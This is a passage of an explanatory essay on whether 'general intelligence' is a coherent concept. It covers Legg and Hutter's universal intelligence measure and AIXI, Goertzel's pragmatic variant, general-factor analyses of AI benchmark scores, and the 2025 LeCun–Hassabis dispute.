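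*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a later essay on LessWrong, goes further than Yudkowsky and holds that people learn all their important mental procedures. Its best evidence is an experiment from 2000. Researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eye went to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That part developed the features of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Some blind people who find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes also process these sounds mainly with "visual" areas of the brain.

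These results make it unlikely that evolution produced a detailed program for each patch of cortex, but they don't show that the mind is a single mechanism. The essay itself assigns separate functions to the hippocampus, the cerebellum and several other structures. *Evolution of general intelligence*, a review of research on humans and other animals, favours a mixture, in which some modules develop automatically and others form when an animal practises a skill until it becomes automatic. A chess master's ability to judge a position quickly would be of the second kind. It looks like a specialised program, but it comes from practice, since humans didn't evolve to play chess.

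Progress in AI since the panel is stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's account than the ferret evidence is. In 2002 he granted that neural networks were generic, because one can train them on many different problems, but insisted that "Genericity is not the same as generality." Engineers have since obtained very broad abilities by training large networks with a few generic methods, without having to design separate levels for concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Training may have produced something like his components within these networks.

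### The 2025 statement

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, returned to the question in online material for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page titled *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, they answer "Yes." They write that a falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can go miles below the surface, but humans have flown faster and dived deeper in machines, without any instinct for flying or diving.

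This is the old argument from unfamiliar tasks. They also put the same emphasis on learning, advising that generality be judged by how much something can learn rather than how much it knows. They imagine two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes to the shop and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can get anywhere and could even help plan the streets of another town.

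They now say more explicitly that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue could play chess but no other board game. A variant of the program that mastered Go also broke records at chess and did well at Atari video games, but it couldn't go out and buy milk. Humans are much more general than either program, but not universal, because there are things no human brain can learn to do unaided. *General intelligence*, a LessWrong reference entry, adds that it would be a fallacy to infer from these limits that there is nothing remarkable about how much more humans can learn than chimpanzees. LeCun and his colleagues come close to that inference when they cite Magnus Carlsen's weakness against chess programs.

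The larger change is that Yudkowsky claims to know less. In 2002 he had a theory of five levels and a long account of how concepts might work. When asked in 2025 how generality works, he and Soares answer, "We don't know." They can say loosely that a more general mind predicts and steers events in a wider range of environments, but they have no way to count environments or compare their difficulty, so it is unclear how to rank two minds that are good at different things. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that intelligence is not a single linear quantity, so an AI could fail at obvious tasks and still have outstanding general intelligence. In 2007 Legg and Hutter had proposed a way to weight and add up environments, which Yudkowsky and Soares mention only in a note, as a definition of "universal intelligence".

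## Legg and Goertzel on measuring and building general intelligence

Three years before the panel, Legg had proposed a way to count environments and compare them, which Yudkowsky and Soares said in 2025 they could not do. Legg and Hutter described intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed each part of that phrase mathematically. Goertzel accepted much of their approach but wanted a theory of minds that have limited computing power and live in one particular world.

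### The universal intelligence measure

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent chooses an action at each step, and its environment sends back an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, but a good agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. Legg and Hutter thought almost any problem could be expressed in this form.

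They defined the universal intelligence of an agent as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. Σ means adding up the weighted rewards for every environment whose behaviour a computer could simulate, and Υ (upsilon) is the total.

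Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter wanted to reward Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

Suppose that only three environments exist. One rewards an agent for alternating between two buttons. In another, the agent must give up a small reward to climb a playground slide and collect a larger one on the way down. The last is chess. The program lengths here are far too short to be realistic:

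| Environment | K | Weight | Simple learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons | 1 | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Slide | 2 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Chess | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.575 | 0.125 |

The learner ranks higher even though it plays chess badly. Legg and Hutter also ranked Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. They pointed out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it.

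They were less sure how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses, a point consistent with Tooby's views, so they wondered whether a person would do much better than some existing learning algorithms.

### AIXI and its approximation

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each the weight 2^(−K). As observations come in, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them. Before each action, it works out what could follow from every course of action under every remaining hypothesis and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

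AIXI resembles the master algorithm whose existence Tooby denied, because it has no built-in knowledge of food, faces or chess. It avoids combinatorial explosion only because its definition allows it unlimited computation. No program can calculate even the complexity K in general. AIXI therefore shows that one can define a perfectly general method, which doesn't contradict Tooby's claim that a finite brain could not use one.

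Monte Carlo AIXI, the program Legg tested in his talk, saves computation by sampling possible futures and considering only a limited family of models, which predict the next observation from recent history. Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues tested it on several small problems, including a maze, noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the board. They did not give it the rules, so it had to learn from observations and rewards. It learned to play the smaller games well and improved at Pac-Man without mastering it. Deep Blue could not have done this, but the problems were much simpler than those a child learns to solve.

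### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg's Summit talk was about turning the formula into a usable test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). According to Bayesian Investor, the test had more than 1,000 environments, and Legg said specifying the full set would take a 50-page paper. He had done much of the work in the previous week. One person who tried a small sample found some environments easy, struggled with others and could not understand the rest.

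Legg and Veness published a fuller version the next year in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They avoided calculating complexity by generating environment programs at random. Each bit added to a program's length halves its probability, so simple environments turn up more often. The programs used a language with eight basic commands, to which Legg and Veness added one for randomness. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100 per step. Legg and Veness ran each program twice, once with gains and losses swapped, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

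In runs of 100,000 steps, the agents finished in the order the researchers expected. The random agent came last. Above it were a "frequency" agent, which mostly repeats the action with the highest average reward so far, and then three increasingly sophisticated versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will lead to in each situation. Monte Carlo AIXI came first, though it did less well in shorter runs because it was slow to build its model of the environment. Giving it more time to plan raised its score. Allowing larger models seemed to stop helping after a certain point, but the results were too uncertain to be sure.

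This ranking supports the test only modestly, since it includes no people. Legg and Veness mention a related experiment, with much simpler environments, in which people did no better than a basic Q-learning program. They suspect that the random patterns in that experiment suited algorithms. Their own test may have a similar problem, because many of its environments looked incomprehensible to them once the programs defining those environments reached about 30 symbols. Someone who fails to find a pattern in such an environment may still be very good at learning a trade or a language.

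### A measure of behaviour

The formula does not depend on how an agent works inside. Legg and Hutter wrote that they would not care if a high scorer were a gigantic look-up table. In the example above, an engineer could combine three specialists, each perfect at one game, with a switch that picks the right one. The combination would score 0.875, the highest possible score and well above the learner's. A high score therefore does not favor either the mosaic view of AI or the one-algorithm view.

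A large enough collection of specialists could come close to the maximum score, even though Legg's actual measure covers infinitely many environments. As Hibbard (2008) pointed out in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, a finite number of environments determines all but a small part of any agent's score. The collection might still need an absurd number of specialists. Legg's measure makes the word "general" precise, but it doesn't settle how a general mind must work.

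### Objections to the measure

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, or technically on the reference machine. If a new language has a one-bit command for chess but needs two bits for the button game and three for the slide, the chess program's score rises to 0.5 and the learner's falls to 0.375, so the ranking reverses. Hibbard proved that for any environment, one can design a reference machine that gives it a weight of 0.5 and all other environments combined a weight close to zero.

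Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could change the ranking, and they suggested limiting the choice to simple machines. Legg and Veness got much the same results after making small changes to their language, but they tried no other language. Someone still has to choose the language, and that choice determines which problems count as normal.

The "no free lunch" theorem is another common objection. Legg and Hutter replied that it assumes every problem counts equally, whereas their formula gives more weight to simple ones. Hibbard investigated what happens without that extra weight. He replaced their environments with finite machines that never return to an earlier state, and gave equal weight to all machines of the same size. Every agent then got the same score. For each machine that gives a high reward for a given action in a given state, there is another that is identical except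 that it gives a low one, so past experience doesn't help an agent predict future rewards.

Hibbard recommended weighting environments so that agents can predict the future from the past, for instance by writing the environments in an ordinary programming language that handles numbers. He did not conclude that measuring intelligence is hopeless, but his result is awkward for anyone who wants a mind with no assumptions. Tooby thought evolution had supplied many specific assumptions, while Legg and Hutter needed only a general one, that simple worlds are more likely than complicated ones.

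Goldfeder and colleagues also reject the definition as "not feasible", since no system with finite resources could do well in all computable environments. Legg and Hutter had compared their definition with the mathematical definition of randomness, which is useful even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, and which practical tests can approximate. This is a good defence of the formula as a standard, but it doesn't make a high score a realistic goal for engineers.

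Legg himself supplied the objection most helpful to Tooby. In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), he proved that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex. For any predictor of sequences of zeros and ones, one can write a program that runs the predictor and always outputs the opposite of its guess. The predictor gets every digit of this program's output wrong, and the program is only slightly longer than the predictor. A short predictor must therefore fail on some fairly simple sequences. Legg also showed that predictors above a certain level of power exist, but that mathematicians cannot prove that any particular predictor is that powerful.

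Tooby was therefore right that no short, elegant program can predict everything. But the theorem doesn't imply that a complex predictor must consist of specialised programs or get its complexity from evolution. A simple training method can produce a very complex model given enough data, as with language models. Natural environments are also seldom designed to defeat one particular predictor, as the sequences in the proof are.

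### Goertzel's general intelligence for the real world

Goertzel had defined intelligence as "Achieving complex goals in complex environments", which Legg and Hutter thought compatible with their definition. They also noted his claim that an AI system he was developing could score arbitrarily well on the ranking behind their measure, given enough resources. The condition about resources became central to Goertzel's theory.

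Goertzel revised their formula in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), which he presented a few months before the panel. He replaced the fixed weights with weights for the environments and goals that a system is likely to face, and called this "pragmatic general intelligence". A further version, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", also accounts for how much computation the system uses. He added a separate measure of breadth, which is high when a system is competent across many different situations, so a chess program could be very efficient and still be narrow.

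By this standard, a person can be highly general in the human world but hopeless in a world of random programs. Legg and Hutter had argued against including resources in the measure of intelligence. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. This fits how people ordinarily use the word. But Goertzel also wanted to know what kinds of mind could exist, which rules out designs that need more computation than the universe can supply.

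Goertzel's theory of how to build a general intelligence was cognitive synergy. In several papers around 2009, he argued that a mind needs different kinds of memory, such as memory for facts, skills and past events, and a suitable learning process for each. Each process alone runs into combinatorial explosion, so when one gets stuck, the others have to narrow its search.

Goertzel's OpenCog design used a form of probabilistic logic to reason about facts and an evolutionary search to find small programs for skills. Suppose a robot has to learn to fetch a cup from a high shelf. The number of possible programs is enormous, but reasoning from what the robot knows about shelves and stools can rule out most of them. The programs that work then give the reasoning process new facts.

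Cosmides and Tooby had also proposed that different mechanisms limit one another's possibilities. But they mostly divided the mind by problem, with one program for kinship and another for food, while Goertzel divided it by type of knowledge. His parts are closer to Yudkowsky's components, since people use a part such as memory for facts in every domain.

The other panellists had little to object to in this middle position. Tooby could welcome its claim that real minds suit particular environments, and Legg could treat Goertzel's formula as a variant of his own. They could still have doubted whether OpenCog would work, but that would be a disagreement about engineering.

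The position is also hard to test. Goertzel later argued that a half-finished system might show little of the complete system's ability, because the benefit comes from all the parts working together. If so, poor early results would not count against the theory, and nobody could tell a promising project from a hopeless one until late. OpenCog did not become a human-level AI, and language models became broadly capable without the kind of built-in synergy Goertzel described.

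### Do AI test scores share a general factor?

Researchers now have enough AI models to analyse them as psychologists analyse people, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as one test. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, writes that the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in human scores. The figures for AI are higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation.

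An earlier study of 29 models instead found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. But as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes, these factors were correlated, so the result is less of an exception than it seems. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that a single factor fitted well but left some patterns unexplained. For example, models that scored well on a test of common sense tended to do worse than expected on a test of truthfulness.

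Krakauer studied how the factor changed as the technology did. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although more than half of the possible scores were missing. For the 19 models with results on all five main tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, one factor explained 90% of the variation. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which could produce such a factor by itself. After Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the factor still explained 77%.

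On four of these tests, the factor explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on. The later period included the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The drop might mean that AI abilities are becoming less correlated, but the later group had only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a change.

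He also argues that the general factor hides specialisation. After he removed the factor, competition mathematics grouped with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming, while most correlations between the two groups were negative. The method partly explains this pattern. If five tests contribute about equally to a factor, removing it forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The two groups may be real, but the negative correlations are poor evidence that improving a model at one skill makes it worse at another.

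A general factor does not show that either AI models or people have a single general ability. Training a larger model on more data may improve many separate skills at once. A mosaic AI would show the same pattern if its builders upgraded all its parts every year.

A strong general factor also doesn't mean that a model is equally good at everything, because test scores can rise together while some remain far below others. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) compared models with a well-educated adult in ten areas of mental ability, each worth ten points. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A person with that profile would need constant care. The total also depends on the decision to weight all ten areas equally, just as Legg's measure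 depends on the choice of reference machine.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, called the concept "complete BS" on a podcast, The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which he said humans play badly because they cannot remember enough possible moves and replies.

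Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". In the same reply, he drew the distinction between general and universal intelligence that Goldfeder and colleagues later disputed. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in what it has to learn. But he argued that human brains and large AI models are general because they are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation. He also found it amazing that brains which "were evolved for hunter gathering" had invented chess, science and the 747.

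The argument about Turing machines relies on a standard that is easy to meet. Given enough memory and the right software, the computer behind Deep Blue could also have carried out any computation, and nobody would call Deep Blue general for that reason. The inventions are better evidence because they show what people achieve with the time and memory they actually have, on problems their ancestors never faced, which is also the basis of Yudkowsky's argument.

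LeCun and Hassabis were mostly judging human generality against different sets of problems. Humans can solve only a tiny fraction of all computable problems, as LeCun's side insists, but they are remarkably general across the problems that arise in human life, as Hassabis says. Goertzel's 2010 formula allows for both answers because the result depends on which environments one chooses to count.

Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, now also measures AI against human abilities. That same month he said on the company's podcast that "minimal AGI", meaning AI agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028.
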